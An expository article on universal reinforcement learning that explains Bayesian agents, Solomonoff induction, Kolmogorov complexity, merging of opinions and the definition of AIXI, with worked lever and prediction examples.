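# Universal reinforcement learning: Bayesian agents in unknown environments, with and without a given reward

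## Agents, environments, rewards and Bayesian learning

Universal reinforcement learning is the mathematical study of agents that learn to act well in an environment about which they know almost nothing at the start. Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with learning by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number that scores how it is doing, and must work out from such numbers what to do next. Practical algorithms rely on strong assumptions about the environment. The universal theory makes essentially one assumption, that some computer program could generate whatever the agent observes, and it mostly ignores limits on memory and computing time. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) therefore presents the theory's agents as models of rational behaviour rather than as efficient software. The best known agent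 is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It averages over all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

### The loop of action and percept

At each time step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a real-valued reward $r_t$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1 \dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts before step $t$.

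A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after each history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each percept after each history and action, and $\mu$ denotes the true environment. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the probabilities of its actions and percepts, each given what came before it.

The agent sees the reward only as a number inside the percept. It isn't given the formula that produces that number, so *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as starting out uncertain about both the reward function and how the environment behaves. The set-up also places the agent outside the environment, and the two interact only through actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It fits a chess program well but a robot badly, because the robot's processor is part of the world the robot acts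 on.

### Value, discounting and the effective horizon

Over an unlimited future the sum of rewards can be infinite, and then it gives no way to rank one policy above another. The usual remedy is a discount function: a sequence of weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ with a finite total, so that distant rewards eventually count for very little. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after a history $h_{<t}$ is the expected discounted sum of future reward, divided by the weight still to come:

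$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}$ denotes the average over all futures that $\pi$ and $\nu$ can produce, each weighted by its probability. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 by convention, and dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps values in the same range. Under geometric discounting, the most common kind, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for some fixed $\gamma$ below 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the next reward has weight 0.1 after this division, and the one after it has weight 0.09. If the next reward is 1 and all later rewards are 0, the value is 0.1, while an unbroken run of 1s has value 1. A policy is optimal in an environment if no other policy has a higher value there after any history.

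The effective horizon measures how far ahead an agent needs to plan. It is the number of future steps that carries all but a chosen small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discounted weight, so an agent that ignores everything beyond it misjudges a value by at most $\varepsilon$. Under geometric discounting with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the effective horizon is 29 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 299 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, whatever the agent's age. With weights $\gamma_t = t^{-2}$, the horizon grows with age and is about $19t$, so an agent at step 100 must look about 1,900 steps ahead.

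### What the general setting gives up

Most of the literature on reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process. In such an environment, the latest observation, called the state, contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. This is known as the Markov property, and a chess position comes close to having it. Leike's counterexample is a trip to the supermarket, where the shopper has to remember which items are missing at home because they cannot see them. General reinforcement learning does not assume the Markov property, full observability or a finite number of states.

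Treating the whole history as the state formally restores the Markov property, but this helps little. The standard algorithms typically rely on visiting each state many times, and a history never repeats because it grows at every step.

The last assumption to drop is that the agent can recover from every mistake. A player who loses an Atari game can start again, but a robot that drives off a cliff may learn nothing more. Researchers call an environment ergodic if every state remains reachable from every other, and many guarantees depend on this. Leike reports a well-known result from Auer and colleagues that bounds an agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy. After $t$ steps the regret is at most of the order $dS\sqrt{At}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, and $d$ the average number of steps it takes to get from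 one state to any other. If the environment contains a trap, a situation that the agent cannot leave and that permanently lowers what it can achieve, then $d$ is infinite and the bound no longer limits the regret.

Traps also make it unclear what counts as a good agent. For example, suppose two environments each have two doors. In the first, the left door leads to lasting reward and the right door to no reward ever; in the second, the doors are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in will fail permanently in one of them, whichever door it tries. Leike deliberately states the general problem without specifying how to weigh success in one environment against failure in another.

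### Bayes' rule on a mixture of environments

An agent that knew the true environment would only have to plan. When the agent doesn't know it, Bayesians replace the true distribution with a mixture of candidate hypotheses, as Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The mixture, written $\xi$, averages all the hypotheses, weighting each by its current probability. After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that percept, and divides by the probability that the mixture gave to it.

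Suppose an agent can pull a lever that gives a reward of 1 or 0. Under hypotheses A, B and C, the probability of a reward of 1 is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the agent starts with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on them. Before the first pull, the mixture probability of a reward of 1 is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.41$. If the agent receives that reward, the weight of hypothesis C rises from 0.2 to $0.2 \times 0.8 / 0.41 \approx 0.39$.

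| | Chance of payment | Weight at the start | After one payment | After two payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Hypothesis C | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Mixture's prediction | | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Now suppose the agent has a second action, a button that always gives a reward of 0.44. All three hypotheses assign that percept probability 1, so pressing the button doesn't change their weights. An agent that counts only the next reward compares the button's 0.44 with the lever's expected 0.41 and presses the button. It learns nothing from this, so it presses the button at every later step, even if the lever actually gives a reward four times out of five.

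An agent that looks two steps ahead and counts both steps equally does better to try the lever first. If the first pull gives a reward, a second pull has an expected reward of 0.54; if it does not, the agent can press the button instead. The total expected reward is $0.41 + 0.41 \times 0.54 + 0.59 \times 0.44 \approx 0.89$, against 0.88 for pressing the button twice. A Bayesian agent therefore explores whenever it estimates that exploring has the higher value, and stops when it no longer does. Under hypothesis C the first pull fails one time in five, and after such a failure an agent that always looks two steps ahead goes back to the button and never pulls the lever again.

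### The grain of truth and the nonparametric class

Bayes' rule shifts probability only among hypotheses that start with some. If the lever pays 65 percent of the time, no amount of data will give that rate any probability, because the table doesn't include it. The grain-of-truth condition requires the true source to have positive prior probability. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, credit the condition to the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer, who published it in 1993.

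Under this condition, the mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least $w$ times its true probability, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment. In the example, with C true and $w = 0.2$, the true probability of everything the agent perceives over its life is at most five times the probability the mixture gives it, so the mixture cannot go on making large errors for ever. For a Bayesian mixture that meets the condition, Leike proves that the estimated value of the policy the agent follows converges to its true value with probability 1. The guarantee does not extend to actions the agent never takes, so the agent at the button judges the button correctly but may stay wrong about the lever.

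For the condition to be plausible, the class of hypotheses has to be very large. Leike's class is infinite, its members can be of any complexity, and no fixed list of parameters picks out one member from the rest. Statisticians call such a class nonparametric. By contrast, someone who models the lever by a single unknown rate, or a ten-state Markov decision process by its table of transition probabilities, has decided in advance how many numbers there are to learn. Leike's class does have to be countable, meaning that its members can be arranged in a list, because every member needs a positive weight and the weights must have a finite sum. Weights on a list can add up to 1 (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on), but positive weights on every member of an uncountable set always have an infinite sum.

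The class of all computable environments is countable, since every program is a finite string of symbols. The universal prior gives every environment in the class some weight, with more for those that have shorter programs. Leike considers it a weak assumption that the true environment is in this class, on the grounds that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable.

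### Where the reward comes from

A Bayesian agent of this kind needs a class of environments, a prior and a discount function. A designer can fix these once, but something must produce the reward at every step. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, treats the computation of reward as external to the agent even when it physically happens inside the robot's body. This is because the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

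Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, concluded from this that AIXI as it stands is not a fully autonomous agent, because some "teacher" must supply the rewards and thereby define the tasks. In the 2014 journal version, which has the same title, Orseau adds that one can therefore argue AIXI is an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent.

The teacher may also get the reward wrong. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might find a way to capture them while losing the game. The program would be doing exactly what it was rewarded for. A stronger learner would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because it would be better at finding such strategies.

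The contrary view is Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a number the agent receives. If that is right, working with rewards loses no generality. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the hypothesis among the field's dogmas. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions it requires, treating a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions on histories.

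Four of their conditions are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which guarantee a utility function whose expected value ranks prospects as the preferences do. One of these axioms, completeness, requires that any two prospects be comparable, which excludes someone who holds that justice and mercy have no common measure. Given the four axioms, one can always define the reward for a step as the resulting change in utility, but computing it may require remembering the entire past.

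For a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, adding the same step before two possible futures may weaken the preference between them, by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step, but may not reverse it. The goal of visiting a museum exactly once violates this axiom, because a future with a visit is better than one without, but worse if a visit has already happened. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, remark that results of this type usually rely on Markov assumptions, which do not apply to agents that work with whole histories.

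Where the reward hypothesis holds, a suitable reward exists, but somebody still has to provide it, which is Orseau's complaint. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for building the reward, but it needs the preferences as input.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose taking rewards from measurable signals in the world, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels, instead of from human judgements made before an action has had any effect. A neural network would select and combine the signals to suit the user's stated goal, and the user's later satisfaction would be used to correct the network. The user, as teacher, would have much less to do, but would still have to state the goal and notice when the chosen signals no longer track it. Orseau instead proposed removing the teacher altogether, with an agent whose only goal is to explore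 its world.

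## Solomonoff induction: learning to predict any computable source

An agent that takes no actions and receives no reward only has to predict what it will observe next. Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for doing this in 1964. Solomonoff induction is a Bayesian mixture whose hypotheses include all computable sources of data, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI extends this mixture to include actions, so the theory of prediction shows how much an agent like AIXI can learn in the easiest case, where it only predicts.

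The usual setting is a sequence of bits, since a computer can store any data as bits. A source is an environment without actions that gives the probability of each next bit after each string of earlier bits. Here $\mu(x)$ is the probability that the sequence starts with the string $x$, and $\mu(b \mid x) = \mu(xb)/\mu(x)$ is the probability that the bit $b$ comes next. An ordinary source is called a measure and satisfies $\mu(x0) + \mu(x1) = \mu(x)$, because one of the two bits must follow.

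### Kolmogorov complexity

The prior needs a number that says how simple a hypothesis is. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that makes a fixed universal Turing machine $U$ print $x$ and halt:

$$K(x) = \min_p\,\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

A universal Turing machine can simulate every other Turing machine, so choosing one is much like choosing a programming language. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. For most strings of a million coin flips, no program that prints the string is much shorter than the string itself.

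The definition requires that no valid program be the beginning of another. The numbers $2^{-K(x)}$ then add up to at most 1 over all strings, so they can serve as prior weights. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two machines' programs. No program can compute $K$, however. A search may find shorter and shorter programs for $x$, but even shorter candidates may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will halt.

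### Two definitions of the universal prior

Solomonoff's definition feeds a universal machine with coin flips. The machine here is monotone, which means that it reads its input once from left to right and never erases output. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output starts with $x$. A given program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

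where the sum runs over the minimal programs whose output starts with $x$. A program is minimal if no shorter beginning of it already produces $x$. A string therefore has a high prior if it has a short program, or if it has many programs.

Suppose, unrealistically, that only three minimal programs produce $x$, with lengths 3, 5 and 5. Then $M(x) = 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16$. Suppose the shortest program prints a 0 next, the second prints a 1, and the third loops forever without printing anything more. The predicted probability of a 0 is then $(1/8)/(3/16) = 2/3$, and that of a 1 is $1/6$. These add up to only $5/6$ because the looping program has the remaining $1/6$ of the weight but prints no next bit. A probability assignment is called a semimeasure if the probabilities of a string's continuations may sum to less than the probability of the string itself. The shortfall is called the semimeasure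 loss.

The second definition is a Bayesian mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, meaning those that a program can approximate from below with estimates that only rise:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the complexity of $\nu$'s position in a fixed list of the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) allows any lower semicomputable weights that sum to at most 1, and uses the name "Solomonoff universal prior" only for the weights $2^{-K}$.

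*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) explains that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. They agree because a universal machine first reads a code that specifies which machine to imitate, then runs that machine on the remaining coin flips, so the probability of the code acts as a prior weight. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter later proved an exact version. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents it as part of a representation theorem: the priors obtained from all universal machines are the same class as the mixtures obtained from all suitable weight functions.

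### Why semimeasures cannot be filtered out

In 1964 Solomonoff considered a mixture over only the computable measures, but no program can list exactly those measures. It would have to decide whether each candidate machine keeps producing output forever, and a machine that has gone silent may be looping or may be about to print. A program can list all monotone machines if it includes those that loop, so Leonid Levin extended the class around 1970 to all lower semicomputable semimeasures. The mixture over this larger class is also lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class.

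Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows why some such extension is necessary. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly computing its probabilities for the next bit and appending a bit to which it gives at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the true next bit a probability above 1/2. Hence no computable predictor learns every computable sequence, and a mixture that learns them all cannot be a computable measure. A lower semicomputable mixture escapes the argument because we can compute rising estimates of its probabilities without knowing how close they are to the true values, so the sequence built against it need not be computable.

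Solomonoff also described how to remove the loss from the finished prior by rescaling the conditional probabilities of the two continuations so that they sum to 1. In the example, this turns $2/3$ and $1/6$ into $4/5$ and $1/5$. The rescaled prior is a measure but is no longer lower semicomputable. Others keep the loss and interpret it as the probability that the sequence ends.

### The dominance bound

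The main theorem follows from the definition of the mixture in a few lines. No term in the sum is negative, so dropping every term except that of the true source $\mu$, with weight $w$, gives

$$\xi(x) \ge w\,\mu(x) \quad\text{for every string } x.$$

This is the inequality that the grain-of-truth condition guarantees, and its name is dominance.

A predictor that gives probability $q$ to the bit that then occurs suffers a log-loss of $-\ln q$, measured in nats. The probability of a string is the product of the conditional probabilities of its bits, so the losses over the whole string add up to $-\ln \xi(x)$. Taking logarithms on both sides of the dominance inequality gives

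$$-\ln \xi(x) - \bigl(-\ln \mu(x)\bigr) \le \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The left side is the extra loss of the mixture compared with a predictor that knows $\mu$. The limit holds for every string of every length. Averaging over the strings that $\mu$ produces gives the usual form of the theorem:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right] \le \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

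If the true source has prior weight $w = 2^{-10}$, the total expected excess loss is at most $10 \ln 2 \approx 6.93$ nats, however long the sequence. This bound equals the loss from guessing ten fair coin flips. The expected excess averages at most 0.007 nats per bit over a thousand bits, and at most 0.000007 over a million. The expected excess at each step is never negative and its total is bounded, so it must tend to 0.

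Hutter shows that the same number limits the expected total of the squared Hellinger distance, a direct measure of the gap between the two predictions. If the source is a fair coin, this distance is at least 0.0101 at each step where the mixture gives either bit a probability of 0.6 or more. The expected total is at most 6.93, so the expected number of such steps is at most 684.

For a source that produces one fixed sequence, the theorem limits the number of wrong guesses. Each time the mixture assigns the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability it assigns to the true sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability never falls below $w = 2^{-10}$, so this happens at most ten times.

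When the source is random, even a predictor that knows $\mu$ never stops making errors, so the mixture should be compared with that predictor. If the informed predictor is expected to make 10,000 errors, Leike's version of the bound implies that the mixture is expected to make at most about 760 more. The excess grows at most with the square root of the informed predictor's errors, so the ratio of the two totals tends to 1. Most of this excess is possible only for sources that are close to a coin flip. Leike proves that if the source never gives a bit a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected excess is at most $6.93/0.1 \approx 69$ errors in total.

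With the universal prior, $w = 2^{-K(\mu)}$ and the bound becomes $K(\mu) \ln 2$, so simple sources can be learned with little error. Hutter argues that these weights are essentially the best possible. Any other prior that a short program can compute improves the bound by at most a constant, and for most sources a number of errors proportional to $K(\mu)$ is unavoidable.

A bound on total errors can be uninformative about a particular case. In Hutter's example, every observation is the same picture, which has a complexity of a million bits. The total bound allows about a million errors, although anyone would expect the same picture again after seeing it a couple of times. A separate bound on future errors depends on the complexity of the source given what the predictor has already seen. After the first picture, this bound allows only a small constant number of errors.

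Convergence is also slow at individual steps. After $n$ ones in a row, $M$ gives a 0 a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. This probability is larger when $n$ has a short description, so a predictor that has seen the sun rise every day gives a higher probability to no sunrise after $2^{20}$ days than after a typical number of days nearby. The total bound limits how often large spikes like this can occur, but no computable sequence with a finite sum bounds all of them from above.

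### Merging of opinions

An agent that plans needs correct beliefs about more than the next bit. It may want to know, for example, whether all the ravens it will ever see are black. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central theorem on such beliefs in 1962. Let $P$ be the true source and $Q$ the learner's probability assignment. $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$ if every event that has probability 0 under $Q$ also has probability 0 under $P$. An event here can concern the whole infinite sequence. If the condition holds, then with $P$-probability 1

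$$\sup_{A}\,\bigl|\,P(A \mid x_{<t}) - Q(A \mid x_{<t})\,\bigr| \to 0,$$

where the supremum is the largest disagreement over all events $A$.

Leike calls this strong merging and lists two successively weaker forms. Weak merging requires $Q$ to become accurate only about the next $d$ bits, for every fixed $d$. Almost weak merging requires the error to vanish only on average over time, so $Q$ may keep making large errors as long as they become increasingly rare.

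Laplace's rule shows the difference between strong and weak merging. After $n$ black ravens and no others, it gives probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$ to the next one being black. It merges weakly with every coin of fixed bias. But the probability it gives to the next $k$ ravens all being black is only $(n+1)/(n+k+1)$, which tends to 0 as $k$ grows. The rule therefore gives probability 0 to all ravens being black, however many black ravens have appeared. The universal prior gives the unbroken sequence of black ravens a positive weight from the start, so if all ravens are black, the probability it gives to that statement tends to 1 as more ravens are observed.

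Which form of merging a learner achieves depends on the ratio $Q/P$ along the observed data:

| Relation of belief $Q$ to source $P$ | Behaviour of $Q/P$ | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Never falls below a fixed positive constant | Strong |
| Absolute continuity | Does not tend to 0, with $P$-probability 1 | Strong |
| Stable ratio | Each step changes it by a factor that tends to 1 | Weak |
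| Weak dominance | May tend to 0, but more slowly than exponentially | Almost weak |

Dominance implies absolute continuity, but the converse is false. In Leike's counterexample, $P$ produces ones with probability 2/3 until the first 0 and then behaves like a fair coin, while $Q$ is a fair coin throughout. On a run of $t$ ones the ratio $Q/P$ is $(3/4)^t$, so it has no positive lower bound that holds for every string. But under $P$ a 0 eventually appears with probability 1, and the ratio stays fixed from then on. A learner that predicts with $Q$ therefore still merges strongly with $P$, but no constant bounds its loss from the beginning.

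A Bayesian mixture dominates each of its members, so $M$ merges strongly with every computable measure. This holds with probability 1, which leaves room for exceptions. Researchers long believed that $M$ also converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, that is, on every sequence that passes all effective tests of randomness for its source. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, reports that the published proof had a gap that cannot be closed, because convergence can fail on some of these sequences, which together have probability 0.

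### Why the results do not carry over to acting

Prediction does not affect the data, just as taking an umbrella does not change the weather. When an agent acts, its data depend on its choices; a patient may die if given the wrong treatment, for example. The mixture still dominates the true environment, but the expectation in the loss bound is now over the histories that the agent's own policy produces, and the beliefs merge only along those histories.

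The agent that always presses the button predicts perfectly, so its excess log-loss is 0, but it learns nothing about the lever because it sees only the consequences of the action it took. A weather forecaster does not have this problem, since the next day's weather shows how every possible forecast would have done.

Merging therefore guarantees correct values only for the policy the agent follows, so Hutter expects value bounds for AIXI to be weaker than the loss bounds for Solomonoff induction. He also notes a technical obstacle, which is that the universal prior assigns probabilities to the agent's percepts but not to its actions.

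### Dependence on the reference machine

The invariance theorem limits the effect of the choice of reference machine to a constant, but the constant can be large. If a translator between two machines is 1,000 bits long, switching machines can add $1{,}000 \ln 2 \approx 693$ nats to the loss bound. On data shorter than 1,000 bits, the predictions can be almost anything, depending on the machine.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a string of ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language with different basic operations, the second program can be shorter, and the prior based on that language may then predict that the next digit is a 1. Solomonoff's definition gives no reason to prefer the first language.

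The usual reply is that the choice of universal prior stops mattering in the long run. Any two universal priors dominate each other up to a constant, so by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins their predictions merge with probability 1. This doesn't justify the early predictions. Sterkenburg also notes that for any two such priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

When there is little new data, Hutter proposes putting existing scientific knowledge in front of it. The predictor then works with a long string, so the choice among reasonable machines matters less. This approach still requires a way to decide which machines are reasonable. In 2009 Hutter described formally identifying natural universal machines as the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

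Averaging over universal machines does not remove the need to justify choosing one. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) puts a second prior over all universal machines to model learning from a dataset instead of a single sequence. Young proves that the resulting priors are exactly the ordinary universal priors. A weighted average over all machines is therefore equivalent to choosing one machine, and the weights need as much justification as the choice of machine.

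Neth also objects that the long-run reply applies to the incomputable priors, whereas a person or a machine can only use computable approximations. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability 0 to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different ones. They may therefore not be absolutely continuous with respect to each other. If they are not, at least one of them gives positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

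Requiring all approximations to exclude the same sequences would add an assumption about the world beyond computability, and the theory was meant to avoid such assumptions. Sterkenburg adds that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of the universal prior for some choice of machine and computing limit. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore gives little guidance without a separate argument for a particular machine.

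This also weakens the claim that the theory justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg points out that the convergence proof uses only dominance, which any positive weights provide. The weights do affect how much the learner can lose before it succeeds. Hutter's near-optimality result favours short programs in this respect, but which programs are short depends on the chosen machine.

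### Sources that no program can simulate

The convergence theorems assume that the source is computable. Hutter considers this assumption safe because a physical system that no program can simulate would overturn the physical Church–Turing thesis. Sterkenburg still regards it as an assumption about the world that is hard to evaluate.

A better defence does not assume that the true source is computable. The inequality for individual strings holds even if $\mu$ is not the true source, so $\mu$ can also be a rival forecaster. The mixture's loss therefore exceeds that of any computable rival by at most $\ln(1/w)$ on every sequence. For example, suppose a coin has a bias $r$ that no program can compute. $M$ does not merge strongly with this source, because the event that the long-run frequency of ones is exactly $r$ has probability 1 under the source and 0 under $M$. But some computable biases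 are arbitrarily close to $r$, and the bound on $M$'s loss relative to forecasters with these biases implies that $M$ achieves almost weak merging.

Sterkenburg objects that $M$ is the best forecaster only relative to a class it does not belong to. If the possible forecasters are the computable ones, Putnam's argument excludes $M$. If they include the lower semicomputable ones, $M$ qualifies as a probability assignment, but its predictions are ratios of two such probabilities, and these ratios are not lower semicomputable. The same problem recurs with still weaker kinds of computability. The inequality remains a valid standard for judging computable forecasters, but the objection counts against calling $M$ a universal prediction method, because nobody could carry out the method.

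Prediction is harder when only part of a sequence follows a rule. In 2009 Hutter asked whether $M$ would learn to predict the even bits of a sequence in which each even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits are incomputable. The pattern is obvious to a person, but the inequality does not settle the question, because it limits only the total loss, and correct guesses at the odd bits could offset errors on the even ones. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane answered in 2011 that the rescaled version of $M$ does converge on the bits that a computable pattern fixes. However, their proof relied on a private communication, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov found no public version of it (*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, 2026).

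Bauwens and Kuznetsov supply the missing convergence rates. Let the error at a step be the probability that the rescaled predictor assigns to the wrong bit. The sum of squared errors over the fixed bits is always finite, with a bound that grows exponentially in the length of the program for the pattern. The plain sum of the errors can grow without limit, although slowly. For some patterns it reaches at least the order of $\log N/(\log\log N)^2$ within $N$ bits. But for a fully computable sequence, the plain sum is always finite.

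The result is relevant to classification, where items alternate with labels and only the labels follow a rule. A program that tells black-and-white films from colour films may be short, but any realistic source of films is very complex. The ordinary bound $K(\mu)\ln 2$ includes the complexity of both the program and the source. For rules that run within a fixed computable time limit, Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the sum of squared errors on the labels is at most a polynomial in the length of the rule, whatever the items are.

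## AIXI: the Bayesian agent that maximizes a given reward

AIXI extends Solomonoff's mixture to a learner that can act and has a reward to maximize. At every step it considers all programs that would have produced its history so far, uses them to predict the consequences of each possible plan, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter call it a nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence. The few remaining parameters matter a great deal because an agent's prior influences which data it collects.

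### The definition

In the interactive version of the universal prior, a program $p$ reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. It must print each percept before it reads the next action, so no percept can depend on later actions. The programs again come from coin flips, so a program of length $\ell$ has weight $2^{-\ell}$, and the mixture is

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

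The sum runs over the minimal programs that read the actions $a_1 \dots a_t$ and produce output starting with the percepts $e_1 \dots e_t$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, which the mixture does not predict. Each percept contains a reward, so every program is a hypothesis about both the task and the world.

The probability of the next percept is a ratio of two such sums:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}.$$

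Programs that contradict the percepts received so far drop out of both sums, and this is all the learning AIXI does. The rest is planning. The highest value that any policy can have under the mixture is

$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\Bigl[\gamma_t r_t+\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\xi(e_{t+1}\mid h_{<t+1}a_{t+1})\bigl[\gamma_{t+1}r_{t+1}+\cdots\bigr]\Bigr],$$

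and AIXI takes an action that attains the outermost maximum.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Suppose the agent's life ends at step $m$. For each history that could precede that step, the innermost sum averages the last reward over the possible percepts, and the innermost maximum picks the best last action. One step earlier, the bracket adds that result to the reward $\gamma_{m-1} r_{m-1}$, the sum averages over the percepts at step $m-1$, and the maximum again picks the best action. The calculation repeats these steps back to the present. For an unlimited future, one takes the limit as $m$ grows. The procedure is called expectimax because it alternates expectations and maxima.

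Each maximum is inside the sums over earlier percepts, so the plan can depend on what the agent will have seen by then. In the earlier example, the agent planned to pull the lever again after a reward and to press the button otherwise. Planning this way requires a very large tree of possible futures. With two actions and three possible percepts, planning ten steps ahead means comparing $6^{10}$ futures, about 60 million, and no program can compute the mixture probabilities on their branches.

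A program that stops producing output contributes no further percepts, and so no further reward. AIXI therefore treats the semimeasure loss like a chance that the world ends, with reward 0 from then on. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) mentions the agent's death as another interpretation, but treats semimeasures mainly as a technical device.

An optimal policy exists because the sets of actions and percepts are finite, the rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. It may not be unique, since two actions can have the same value, and AIXI may then take either. The plan is also consistent over time. Each discount weight belongs to a fixed time step, so when the agent reaches a history it had foreseen, it still prefers what it had planned to do there.

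Besides its actions, percepts and reward, AIXI requires two choices, the discount function and the reference machine. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000), which introduced the agent, describes the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. In 2015, Hutter and Leike showed that the choice of reference machine matters at least as much.

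### Two levers

In a simple example, a Bayesian agent chooses between two levers. Lever A gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The agent believes that lever B always gives 1, with probability 0.4, or always gives 0, with probability 0.6. Its discount factor is 0.9, so the next step has a tenth of the total weight of all remaining steps.

Suppose first that the agent can return to A after one pull of B. If B gives a reward of 1, the agent stays with it and the value is 1. If B gives 0, the agent gets nothing for one step and then 0.5 on every later step, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Trying B is therefore worth $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.45 = 0.67$. If the agent instead believes that it can never leave B after pulling it, the case where B gives 0 is worth 0.

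| Plan | If B pays 1 | If B pays 0 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Try B, return possible | 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Try B, no return | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

The agent tries B in the first situation and stays with A in the second. An agent that knew the truth about B from the start would have an average value of $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.70$, so when return is possible, having to learn about B by trying it lowers the average value by only 0.03. The agent would still try B if it gave the good case a much lower probability, as long as that probability was above 1/11.

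When the agent believes that B is permanent, it never learns whether it was right. Lever A gives the same reward under both hypotheses, so pulling it leaves the probability at 0.4 forever. If B would have given a reward of 1 and the agent could have left it at any time, the agent forgoes half of the achievable reward forever. Throughout, it correctly estimates that it will receive 0.5 per step.

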